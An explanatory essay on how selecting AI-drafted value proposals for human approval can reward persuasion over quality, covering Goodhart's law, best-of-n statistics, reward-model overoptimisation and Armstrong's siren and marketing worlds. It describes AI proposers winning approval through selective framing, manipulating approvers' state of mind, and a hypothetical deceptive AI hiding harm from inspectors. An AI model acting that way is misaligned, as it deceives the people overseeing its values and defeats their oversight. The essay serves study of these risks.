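# Optimisation pressure on human approval when AI systems draft value proposals

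## How AI systems draft values for people to approve

Developers of large language models write down, in ordinary language, how they want their models to behave. Anthropic calls its document for Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles in two stages. The model first learns from answers it has revised against the principles. Later, feedback based on the principles replaces human ratings in steering training. Changing the document's wording can therefore change how the model treats everyone who uses it.

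*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the first such constitution had fewer than 350 words and that its writers picked the principles ad hoc for research. The 2023 successor borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and a set of rules from DeepMind. Other projects turned to the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how people proposed and voted on principles through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and researchers then grouped and rewrote the results by hand.

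Drafting value proposals by hand becomes impractical with millions of contributors. Language models draft quickly, so AI systems have begun to take over parts of the work, and people read proposed values in words that an AI system chose. If the drafting process also favours whatever people accept, drafts can come to win acceptance through framing, selective emphasis and persuasive explanation instead of by being good.

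A value proposal, or draft, is a text stating values, principles or rules for an AI system, which someone submits to people to accept or reject. The proposer is the AI system that writes the draft and its explanation, together with the training and selection procedure behind it. An approver is a person whose acceptance the draft needs.

### The drafting loop

A panel might have to accept or reject one AI-drafted clause on when an assistant may override a user's stated wish for the user's own good. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life, and also to weigh the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. These instructions can conflict, for example when a woman recovering from an operation tells the assistant that runs her calendar to cancel all her hospital check-ups. The assistant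 could cancel them, argue first and then cancel, wait a day, or refuse.

People first write down what they would want from an assistant or rank sample responses to cases like this one. A language model turns this material into candidate clauses. This model is the base drafter, the system that generates drafts before any selection for approval. One candidate might read, "The assistant may decline or delay a request that would seriously damage the user's long-term wellbeing." Another might let the assistant voice its concern once and then require it to comply. A selection step scores the candidates and passes one on. The proposer adds an explanation with reasons, examples and answers to likely objections. The panel reads the clause and the explanation, then votes. If it votes no, the proposer receives the panel's objections, revises the clause, the explanation or both, and resubmits.

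The approvers lose some information at each stage. They vote on a single clause, and unless someone shows them the discarded candidates or the original statements, they know only what the explanation includes about them.

People can run a similar loop without an AI proposer. In the process that Beltoft and colleagues recommend for national AI models, citizens propose and contest provisions and a committee decides. Where reasonable disagreement persists, the document includes a minority formulation beside the main one. They argue that the same body should draft both, because a minority text written elsewhere would be worse written and its supporters would lose for that reason. Their concern depends on a distinction between how good a position is and how well it is expressed.

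### Quality, approval and persuasion

Three letters keep that distinction in view. *V* is the quality of a draft: how good it is by the approvers' own well-informed, unhurried judgement. *A* is its approval, the acceptance that a vote, rating or ranking actually measures. *P* is the persuasion component, the part of approval that comes from presentation and would vanish if the approvers understood the draft fully. On a common scale, and leaving aside chance variation such as who happened to sit on the panel, this gives

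*A* = *V* + *P*.

The panel might give the override clause 5 out of 10 after a week of study with access to hard cases and critics, but 7 after a single afternoon with a reassuring explanation, so *P* is 2. A dry, legalistic explanation of the same clause might get a 4, which makes *P* minus 1. Bad presentation can lead people to reject a good draft, so a proposer helps the approvers when it explains its drafts clearly.

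Only *A* is easy to observe. Estimating *V* requires giving approvers time and information that they normally lack. Panel members may still disagree, so a panel's *V* summarises several considered judgements. The definition also holds the approvers' standards fixed while they learn what the draft would do.

Informing an approver brings *A* closer to *V*, whether that means up or down, while persuading, in the sense used here, moves *A* by way of *P*. An explanation of the override clause could include only the story of a user in a suicidal crisis whom the assistant talked out of a dangerous plan, or it could also include the woman who has thought about her check-ups for months and wants no more of them. Both stories may be accurate, but a panel that hears only about the crisis will probably rate the clause higher than it would after hearing about both.

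A moving story can inform a panel member who had never thought about people in crisis, and a list of true statements can mislead by what it leaves out, so whether a sentence appeals to emotion or argument doesn't determine whether it informs or misleads. Reading the sentence alone doesn't settle this either, because its effect depends on what the approver already knew. The test is whether the approval it won would survive if the approver understood the rest of the relevant facts.

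Wording is a little harder to assign to *V* or *P*, because approvers read a value proposal and a model may later learn from it. Askell and colleagues wrote their document primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its text is mainly for humans. A phrase changes *V* if it changes what the trained model will do, but its effect belongs to *P* if it only changes how comfortable the panel feels about the same behaviour.

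Models of participatory drafting can leave this component out. Beltoft and colleagues simulated their process with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers assumed to be benign. When ill-intentioned citizens tried to push harmful provisions through, the process held up until they made up more than 55% of the population. But every honest committee member judges a provision's harmfulness correctly with a fixed probability of 0.85, however skilfully its author wrote it. A proposer that learned to raise *P* would lower that probability, and presumably the 55% threshold too.

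### Grounded Constitutional AI

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of the loop's first half, a method called Grounded Constitutional AI that condenses many human comments into a short list of principles. Some comments come from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators compared two model responses and explained their preference. The rest come from the PRISM survey, whose respondents described in their own words what principles an AI should follow regardless of its task.

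The written reasons matter because a preference alone is consistent with many principles. In one HelpSteer2 comparison, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and the annotator prefers the longer of two requests for clarification because the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive. Without that reason, a model might infer that people want more detail. The survey helps capture principles that a model already follows, which people seldom mention when they comment on its answers. Words related to fairness appear in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 records that Bell and colleagues analysed and in 11.5% of the PRISM answers.

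The pipeline has four steps.

The first step is to generate candidate principles. One language model rewrites each annotator's reason as a general principle, and another splits each survey answer into separate principles. In a worked example, a respondent wants an AI that is friendly and uplifting, gives no vile or unethical responses, remembers past conversations and is always respectful. The model returns three principles, none of them about respect. The final constitution does include a principle about respectful interaction, but the example shows how a contributor's point can be lost before anyone scores or votes on the candidates.

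Clustering then removes duplicates and finds themes. An embedding model converts each candidate into a list of numbers, so that candidates with similar meanings lie close together, and an algorithm groups nearby candidates. Bell and colleagues cluster the survey answers with a variant called proportionally fair clustering, which is meant to keep different value groups represented in the result.

In the summarisation step, a language model writes one principle for each cluster, covering the five candidates nearest its centre. From this point on, the wording is the model's own, and no participant has written or read the exact sentence it produces.

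Scoring and selection work differently for the two kinds of input. For a principle that came from annotators' reasons, a language model looks at the original comparisons and picks the response that fits the principle better, or abstains where the principle has no bearing. The score is

correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9).

Adding 9 to the denominator lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in all 9 of its relevant comparisons scores 0.5, while one that is right in 70 out of 91 scores 0.7. Survey principles have no comparisons to predict, so the method ranks their clusters by how close together the members are, as a rough proxy for consensus. The final constitution includes the five top-ranked principles from each source.

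Close clustering is decent evidence that several people said similar things, but much weaker evidence that they would accept the sentence a model wrote on their behalf. Bell and colleagues point out that stakeholders have never seen the scored principles and that nobody should read the scores as expressions of support. Most participants in their survey preferred the result to a constitution from an earlier method, but Bell and colleagues describe the outputs as candidates that the people concerned must still discuss and ratify, and their method has no ratification step.

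Neither score measures *A*, so the pipeline puts little pressure on drafts to please approvers. That pressure would increase if a developer added a ratification vote and then adjusted the prompts and summaries until the constitutions passed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 lists "several Claude models" among its authors. According to the acknowledgements, Amanda Askell wrote most of the document and led its development through multiple rounds of revision, while Claude models commented on drafts and often supplied first-draft text for the human authors. The acknowledgements do not indicate how much of that text is in the published version.

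Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution*, its post announcing the document, that Claude also uses the constitution to create training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses. A model shaped by one edition may therefore help write the next. Askell and colleagues hope eventually to have contributions "from the very model being trained on the document", and they want more formal ways to collect Claude's views. Human authors decide what to keep, so they are approvers in the sense defined above, even if no one holds a vote.

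OpenAI automated more of the search for changes. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each ranked four candidate responses to at least five prompts on which reasonable people might differ. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

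The company tried two procedures for turning the disagreements into amendments. In the "fully-automated loop", a reasoning model analysed the participants' rankings and reasons, proposed changes to the Spec, and tested each change by having the ranker apply the amended text. It kept the changes that raised agreement with the participants' rankings. In the "human-first loop", a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher recognised that participants would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated procedure missed, but the automated procedure can handle far more participants.

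OpenAI's staff reworked the proposals by hand during internal review, adopting some, deferring others and setting the rest aside. The participants ranked responses but never voted on the proposed rules. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with them and would have to go back to them to find out whether they agreed. So the participants' preferences guided the search, but OpenAI's staff approved the results. In a later account of its ordinary procedure, the company says that anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version.

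### How approval pressure enters

Selection pressure is how strongly a process favours drafts that people are likely to approve. It can come from training, choosing among candidate drafts, and revising a draft after it is rejected.

Training on ratings changes the proposer itself. People rate drafts or explanations, and training makes the proposer more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. Since human ratings are slow and expensive, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and use its scores in place of people's. Even the first draft from a proposer trained this way leans towards what raters liked. A system may also have picked up this leaning in earlier, more general training. OpenAI warns that its ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

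Choosing among candidates does not change the system that proposes them. The simplest version is best-of-n, which generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A developer could have a model write twenty explanations of the override clause, try each on a small group, and show the panel only the highest-scoring one. OpenAI's automated loop filtered its amendments in a similar way, but it scored a rule by its effect on the ranking of responses, not by whether people liked the rule when they read it.

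Even an indirect score can favour one phrasing over another. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, used language models to rewrite 185 statements about AI behaviour as principles, and corrected about 11.5% of them by hand. They then measured how often a model applying each principle chose the same response as human annotators. Positively framed principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" response, matched human choices better than negatively framed ones, such as choosing the "least unreliable". The two phrases mean almost the same thing, yet a filter on that score would tend to keep the positive one.

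Revision after rejection adds pressure because the proposer learns more from each attempt about which features this particular panel notices. Suppose the panel rejects the override clause as paternalistic. The proposer could require the assistant to inform the user and to comply if she repeats her request, which answers the objection and probably raises *V*. Or it could replace "decline or delay" with "support the user's deeper goals", which leaves the assistant just as free to refuse. If the panel accepts either version, the loop records a success and cannot distinguish a substantive fix from a change in wording.

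This can happen without the drafter intending to deceive the panel or knowing what the panel overlooks. A base drafter may vary its explanations roughly at random, and one of them may happen not to mention the woman with the check-ups. Panel members who do not think of her on their own will like the clause better, and a procedure that keeps the best-rated explanation will keep that one. A developer who checked the winning explanation for false statements might find none.

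## What selecting the most approved draft does to its quality

A developer who keeps the most approved draft turns approval from a measure of quality into a target. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, two economic quantities may move together for years but stop doing so when a central bank steers one to control the other. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which discusses the auditing of British universities.

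Neither wording settles whether selecting on approval makes a value proposal better or worse. That depends on why approval and quality come apart.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. Suppose a developer has a model write 100 versions of the override clause and has a small group rate each one. The version with the highest rating is probably better than average, but its explanation was probably also unusually soothing and its group unusually lenient, because selecting for a high score selects for everything that raises it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world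 they act in, treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because the developer can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how far to discount a high score. The discount corrects the developer's expectations, but if it is the same for every draft, it doesn't change which one is selected.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches drafts unlike those for which approval was a decent guide to quality. In ordinary versions of the clause, adding a safeguard such as a confirmation step or a waiting period may both please the panel and improve the clause. But a search through thousands of versions could find one with fifteen safeguards that the panel likes best, even though it makes the woman who wants to cancel her check-ups keep confirming her wish for a fortnight. *Embedded Agency* relates extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and describes extremal failures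 as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Versions with worked examples may have been better in the past because drafters who had thought hard about the clause could easily supply examples. If the developer tells the proposer to attach examples to every version, the examples no longer indicate careful thought, and approval may rise even though the clause has not changed.

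Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. A company that sells hospital scheduling software might want assistants to keep appointments. If it knew that the panel's ratings decided the outcome, it could write hundreds of versions of a clause letting the assistant refuse cancellations and submit only the most likeable. By selecting for approval, the developer would then advance the company's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A developer who rewards the proposer for approval may get a similar result, because training then favours anything that raises approval, such as submitting the clause at the end of a long session.

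### The expected quality of the best of n drafts

The effect of best-of-n selection can be worked out exactly if the scores follow bell curves. The equation for approval now needs a term for chance variation:

*A* = *V* + *P* + noise.

Suppose that *V*, *P* and the noise are jointly normal across the base drafter's output, that each averages 0, and that the noise is unrelated to *V* and *P*. Here sd means standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, and cov means covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

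The most approved of n drafts has an expected approval of sd(*A*) × *m*(n), where *m*(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It equals 1.54 for n = 10 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. With normal variables, each extra point of approval predicts cov(*V*, *A*) / sd(*A*)² extra points of quality. Multiplying the two gives

expected *V* of the winner = [cov(*V*, *A*) / sd(*A*)] × *m*(n).

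Since the noise is unrelated to quality, cov(*V*, *A*) is simply sd(*V*)² + cov(*V*, *P*).

The number of drafts affects only *m*(n), which is positive for any n above 1 and grows slowly. A hundred times as many drafts roughly doubles it. Selecting from more drafts therefore moves quality further in the same direction, which depends on the sign of the covariance.

Let *V* and *P* be independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then cov(*V*, *A*) is 1 and sd(*A*) is √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5. The winner's expected quality is 1.54 / 1.5 = 1.03 for ten drafts and 2.16 for a thousand, and its expected *P* is the same in each case.

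Now let *P* have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with *V*, so that better drafts tend to be less persuasive. The covariance of *V* and *P* is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, so cov(*V*, *A*) is −0.2, and sd(*A*) is √(1 + 4 − 2.4 + 0.25) = 1.69. Expected quality falls from −0.18 to −0.38 as n rises from 10 to 1,000.

| Relation of *V* and *P* | n | Approval *A* | Quality *V* | Persuasion *P* |
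|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal spread | 10 | 2.31 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Independent, equal spread | 1,000 | 4.86 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Correlation −0.6, *P* more spread out | 10 | 2.60 | −0.18 | 2.55 |
| Correlation −0.6, *P* more spread out | 1,000 | 5.47 | −0.38 | 5.38 |

(Noise accounts for the rest of the approval.)

When *V* and *P* are independent, a long search helps, because the most approved of a thousand drafts is better than the most approved of ten. But the panel rates the chosen draft at more than twice what it deserves, which creates misplaced confidence. With the negative correlation, the developer would have done better to pick a draft at random, yet the approval figures look even more encouraging. Someone who sees only *A* cannot tell these cases apart.

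A negative correlation between quality and persuasion is plausible for value proposals. A good override clause has to deal with the woman and her check-ups, and explaining it honestly means admitting that some users will be unhappy with the outcome. A clause that ignores her is easier to present. But selecting the most approved draft lowers quality only if the correlation is below −sd(*V*) / sd(*P*), which is −0.5 in the example. This is possible only if persuasion varies more from draft to draft than quality does.

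*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves a general version of this condition for a normally distributed goal and error with any covariance. For value drafts, the error is *P* and noise together. If the goal varies more than the error, pushing the measure up without limit also pushes the goal up without limit, which the paper calls the benign form of Goodhart's law. Even so, the correlation between goal and measure shrinks towards zero among the top scorers, so approval becomes a poor guide for choosing between drafts that are all very popular.

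How much the drafts differ in quality depends on what the developer varies. If a model writes twenty explanations of one fixed clause, *V* is the same for all of them, and selection can raise only *P* and noise. This helps only while the explanation makes the clause seem worse than it is. After that, it just inflates the rating. Something similar may happen as base drafters improve, because drafts that are all competent in substance differ mainly in presentation, so selection would act mostly on presentation.

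### When a few drafts are extremely persuasive

Extreme values are very rare under a bell curve. Under a heavy-tailed distribution they are still uncommon, but frequent enough to dominate a large sample. If two people have an unusually large combined height, both are probably tall. If they have an unusually large combined fortune, one of them is probably very rich, and the other may not be.

The persuasion component could be heavy-tailed, with a few explanations adding far more approval than the rest. Suppose one explanation in a thousand adds 20 points of approval, whatever the clause says, and the others add nothing. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and there is no noise. With ten drafts, the lucky explanation seldom appears, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.5. With a hundred, it rises to about 2.3. With a thousand, there is a 63% chance that at least one draft has the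 lucky explanation, and such a draft wins even if its clause is mediocre. Expected quality drops to about 1.4. In a truly heavy-tailed distribution, rarer and larger boosts are always possible, so a longer search keeps finding winners whose scores come almost entirely from luck.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result about scores that are the sum of true value and an independent error, where the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a much lighter tail. As theIQ-style cutoff for selection rises, the expected true value of the outputs above it returns to the overall average, as if there had been no selection, even though approval grows without limit. If the independent error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper bound, quality can grow without limit too. A panel that rates drafts out of 10 can't give unlimited scores, so these results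 describe a reward model's scores better than a panel's votes. The same statistics also apply to "marketing worlds", proposals that very strong search finds because they look good, though they aren't.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The weak form arises when persuasiveness is heavy-tailed and independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong form in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, as if the worst clauses tended to have the most persuasive explanations. The expected value of the goal then falls to its minimum as the measure rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so light tails do not prevent the harm when persuasiveness depends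 on quality in this way.

Even errors that average out to zero can stop selection from working. Kwa and colleagues consider a case in which the score is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. A panel might judge this way if it could recognise an excellent or terrible override clause but had to guess about the rest. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling drafts that the panel happened to overrate, so the winner is unlikely to be outstanding, however long the search continues.

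Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scores have heavy tails by using two open-source reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous test on random text. That suggests the models' errors are light-tailed. It is little evidence about how people react to a moving story, since the texts were not attempts to persuade anyone and no human read them.

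### Measured curves of score against true reward

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human ratings would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict the gold model's labels on pairs of answers. They then selected answers by proxy score and scored the selected answers with the gold model. As selection became stronger, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

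For best-of-n selection, the average gold score of the winners followed the curve

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers depart from the base model's normal output. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at up to n = 60,000.

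The α*d* part of the curve matches the normal model, because *m*(n) grows roughly in proportion to *d*, but the −β*d*² part doesn't. With normal variables, quality either rises throughout or falls throughout, so a curve that turns downwards means the relation between score and true reward changes as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues reason similarly and attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better throughout a proxy's training data, the proxy may score longer answers higher at any length, and strong selection will then favour answers that are far too long. Kwa and colleagues, having found light tails, also suspect that high errors and low true value go together.

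Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger base model did not move the peak much. The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality.

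*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces the rise and fall in an exact calculation with a handful of possible outputs, two of which are rare, poor and overrated by the score. Without selection, the average true reward is about 0.31. As n grows, it first climbs to 0.68, because selection favours good outputs and the overrated ones seldom appear. It then falls towards 0.10 as the overrated ones appear among the n outputs almost every time. These outputs leave the developer worse off than no selection would, unlike the lucky explanations above, which were attached to clauses of average quality.

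The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports later work showing that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n style methods. That result must depend on assumptions about how score and true reward are related, because with independent normal components true reward does not decline at any n.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the highest gold score selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were noise-free, and about 95% to 96% when a third of them differed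 from the gold model's true preference.

In their theoretical model, the possible gain is at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread of true reward, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further selection has no more information about true reward to draw on. For best-of-n, this means that the number of candidates worth generating grows roughly in step with the number of comparisons. The gain itself grows very slowly. By this formula, doubling it when data is the limit takes about the fourth power of the original number of relevant comparisons. Aouad and colleagues liken the whole process to picking the best of a series of normal draws using noisy comparisons, as in the calculation above, and leave human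 preferences to future work.

These experiments have limited bearing on value drafts because the gold model stands in for the people whose ratings the proxy predicts, so its score corresponds to *A*, not *V*. The curves show how a reward model's prediction of approval fails under optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that raters may also choose options that only appear to match what they want, a problem their set-up leaves out. More comparisons, or fresh ones, help a reward model predict the panel's ratings, but they can't remove *P*, because the raters also respond to presentation. A developer who tests every draft on real people avoids the reward model's errors but may still select a bad clause because its explanation is persuasive.

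### Finding out which case applies

A developer would need to estimate both *V* and *A* to know what selection does to value drafts. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a suitable kind of audit for best-of-n selection in general. The audit takes a fixed pool of outputs, measures true utility on an audit set, and estimates how utility changes with an output's rank by score. The estimate indicates when selecting from more candidates stops improving true utility. The audit uses ranks, so it works the same whether the score is a percentage of votes or a rating out of 10.

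For the override clause, the developer could generate a thousand versions, collect ordinary ratings for each, and sample versions from every part of the ranking. Other people would then judge the quality of each sampled version after studying it for a week. If quality rises all the way to the top of the ranking, selection from a pool of this size is helping. If quality rises and then returns to the average near the top, that would suggest that rare, very persuasive explanations are reaching the top. If it falls below the average there, popularity and quality conflict.

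The people who judge quality need to be different from those who gave the ratings, since the same leniency or memorable story could otherwise affect both scores and make approval look like a more reliable guide to quality than it is. Showing each version to two ordinary panels would help separate *P* from noise, because persuasive wording should raise both panels' ratings, while a lenient panel raises only its own.

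Such an audit would take a lot of work. In the worked example where quality falls, the correlation between *V* and *A* is only −0.12, and the developer would need careful judgements on nearly 300 randomly chosen drafts to distinguish it from zero with the usual 95% confidence. The top of the ranking needs extra attention, because a few exceptionally persuasive drafts barely affect the overall correlation but determine which draft is selected. Even then, a pool of a thousand is weak evidence about the best of a hundred thousand. If the developer then trains the proposer on the panel's votes, the next pool will contain different drafts, possibly with a different relation between approval and quality, so the audit would have to be repeated.

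## The argument that very strong search finds proposals that only look good

Researchers can learn little about a much longer search by auditing a thousand drafts, so some have reasoned about the extreme case, in which a search covers every possible proposal and keeps the one people like most. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong set out the best-known version of this argument in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). In it, an AI designs entire future worlds as its proposals, people inspect them, and any world they approve becomes real.

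### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong begins with an AI that is secretly evil but must present and carry out its designs honestly, so it can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show. People judge these worlds by what he calls inspection criteria, which include their values as well as how they look around a world, which first impressions they follow up, and any schemes they have for finding out what is really going on. However careful people are, these criteria are far simpler than a universe, so a design can satisfy all of them and still contain enormous suffering in places where nobody looks. Armstrong calls this a siren world.

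More time may not help the inspectors. In his example, a siren world looks complicated and wrong at first, but the longer someone studies it, the better she seems to understand her own values, and she finds an answer to every doubt. This is a problem for anyone who wants to estimate *V*, because a week of study with hard cases and critics is also a kind of inspection. A misleading proposal is less likely to pass that study than an afternoon's vote, but if a developer selected drafts on the study's results, the drafts would be optimised for those results too.

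The evil AI is unnecessary, because any siren world it could design is one of the possible worlds, and a search through all of them will come across it. Good worlds may well be more common, since a siren world needs both its horrors and the machinery to hide them, but the search picks the world that most impresses the inspectors rather than a random one. Armstrong calls a world at the top of that ranking a marketing world.

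The builder of a siren world wants the harm and hides it behind an attractive surface. In a marketing world the harm is a side effect, so a neutral AI that maximised approval would also end up with one. Wherever a world could look slightly better by being slightly worse, the worse version ranks higher. In the terms of the previous section, siren worlds are a case of adversarial Goodhart because their builder is hostile, whereas marketing worlds are mainly a case of extremal Goodhart.

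To explain why a very strong search would favour worlds that only look good, Armstrong imagines two superintelligent AIs whose worlds an outside observer will score. One looks after independent, happy people without coercing them. The other controls human-like puppets and can make them do anything or appear to feel anything, so it has more ways to raise its score. More generally, if any bad world can look better to the observer than every good one, the highest-scoring world will be a bad one.

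Adding checks doesn't change this if the search also selects for passing them. If worlds are judged by a summary, an automated test and a brief human inspection, the search will find one that sounds good in summary, passes the test and appeals to the inspector.

### From worlds to value drafts

A panel can read the whole override clause in a few seconds, whereas it couldn't inspect every part of a universe. But it can't foresee everything that a model trained on the clause will do. The 16-word version that lets the assistant "decline or delay" a harmful request could apply to cancelled check-ups, crash diets, gambling, risky loans and resignation letters in millions of conversations. Even if the panel discusses twenty cases, its inspection criteria are much simpler than the behaviour it is approving.

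The short text does give a hostile drafter less to work with, and panel members can pool the cases they think of. But the explanation that comes with the clause can be much longer, and the proposer can adapt it to its readers.

The argument's force also depends on how close real drafting comes to an unrestricted search. Armstrong considers a siren or marketing world very unlikely to turn up among a thousand random worlds, and a developer who keeps the best of a thousand drafts is not searching much harder than that. But after many rounds of training on approval, a proposer may routinely write explanations that the base drafter would have produced once in a billion attempts. In that case, the number of drafts people see greatly understates the strength of the search.

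### Optimising the approver

A proposer can raise approval by changing the draft or by changing the people who read it. In *User maximization*, an entry on the website Arbital, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky states that an instruction to maximise a quantity that includes a user's response is also an instruction to optimise the user. His example is an AI that maximises the probability that the user's instructions are carried out. If the instructions are a variable in this quantity rather than fixed beforehand, the AI can raise this probability by getting the user to give it easier instructions.

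For value drafts, let *d* be the draft, *e* the explanation and *s* the panel's state of mind when it votes, meaning what its members know, expect and fear. The explanation affects the state of mind, so a proposer that maximises approval is maximising

*A*(*d*, *s*(*e*))

over *d* and *e* together. It may be easier to change *s* than to improve *d*. An explanation that opens with the user in a suicidal crisis leaves the clause as it was but makes the panel more afraid of assistants that simply obey. A vote gained by informing the panel and a vote gained by frightening it count the same in the quantity the proposer maximises.

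OpenAI's automated loop for amending its Model Spec partly avoided this problem. The participants ranked the responses before the model proposed any amendments, so the model could misinterpret what they wanted but could not influence their rankings. In a loop where the panel votes, objects and votes again, the model's proposals can affect how the panel responds.

### Is it easier to be good than to look good?

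Several commenters on Armstrong's post doubted that the highest-scoring proposals would look good without being good. One argued that a seductive AI has to understand people's values, as a benevolent AI does, but also needs a concept of seduction, which would make it more complicated and presumably rarer. Armstrong agreed that siren worlds are rare. They are dangerous because they score so highly that a search that keeps only the top scorer can find one, however many good worlds there are.

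The objection is more convincing for a proposer with modest abilities. If the easiest way to make a panel like the override clause is to fix its flaws, such a proposer will mostly fix them. Another commenter argued that this might not last, because improvements become harder to find as something gets closer to perfect, while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy.

Suppose the first hour of work on the clause adds 1 point of approval, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, while every hour of work on the explanation adds 1/4. A proposer that maximises approval will work on the clause for three or four hours, then put all its later effort into the explanation, and so into *P*. This doesn't make the clause worse. Quality falls only if some gain in approval requires undoing earlier work. For example, the proposer might delete a sentence that protects the woman with the check-ups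 because the sentence prompts awkward questions.

Another objection was that good outcomes tend to occur together. If someone optimises a car for speed and efficiency but forgets to mention aerodynamics, the car still won't be shaped like a brick, because a brick would be slow. Similarly, a society optimised for education, freedom and fairly shared wealth would probably have little crime, even if nobody had listed crime. Armstrong replied that because resources are finite, the world with the most of one good thing may have little of another, even if many worlds have plenty of both. Another reader remarked that an optimiser could make a brick-shaped car fast by removing the air.

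Cars are also an easier case than value drafts because people can measure a car's speed by driving it. If judges scored cars from photographs, the winner would be a car that looked fast. Approving a clause that nobody has tried out is more like judging a car from a photograph.

One commenter suggested measuring how far good things come together by giving the AI only half of the constraints and counting how often its solution also satisfies the other half. For the override clause, a developer could collect forty hard cases, use twenty in the search, and test the winning clause on the other twenty. If the clause did equally well on those, that would support the car argument. But the test can't include cases that nobody thought of, which are where a marketing draft would be most likely to fail.

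### Would a weaker search do any better?

Armstrong had suggested settling for any acceptable world, an approach known as satisficing. Some commenters accepted that the most approved world is not the best one but denied that a weaker search would help. They pointed out that a lower bar admits both better and worse worlds than the most approved one. If approval and quality were unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the most approved world would on average be as good as one picked at random. Since people at least try to approve of good things, it should be somewhat better.

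Armstrong answered that effort spent on what people measure is often taken from what they don't measure. For example, a world with as many bananas as possible will probably have no apples. The disagreement is therefore about whether higher approval means lower quality among the most popular proposals, and general facts about search don't settle that.

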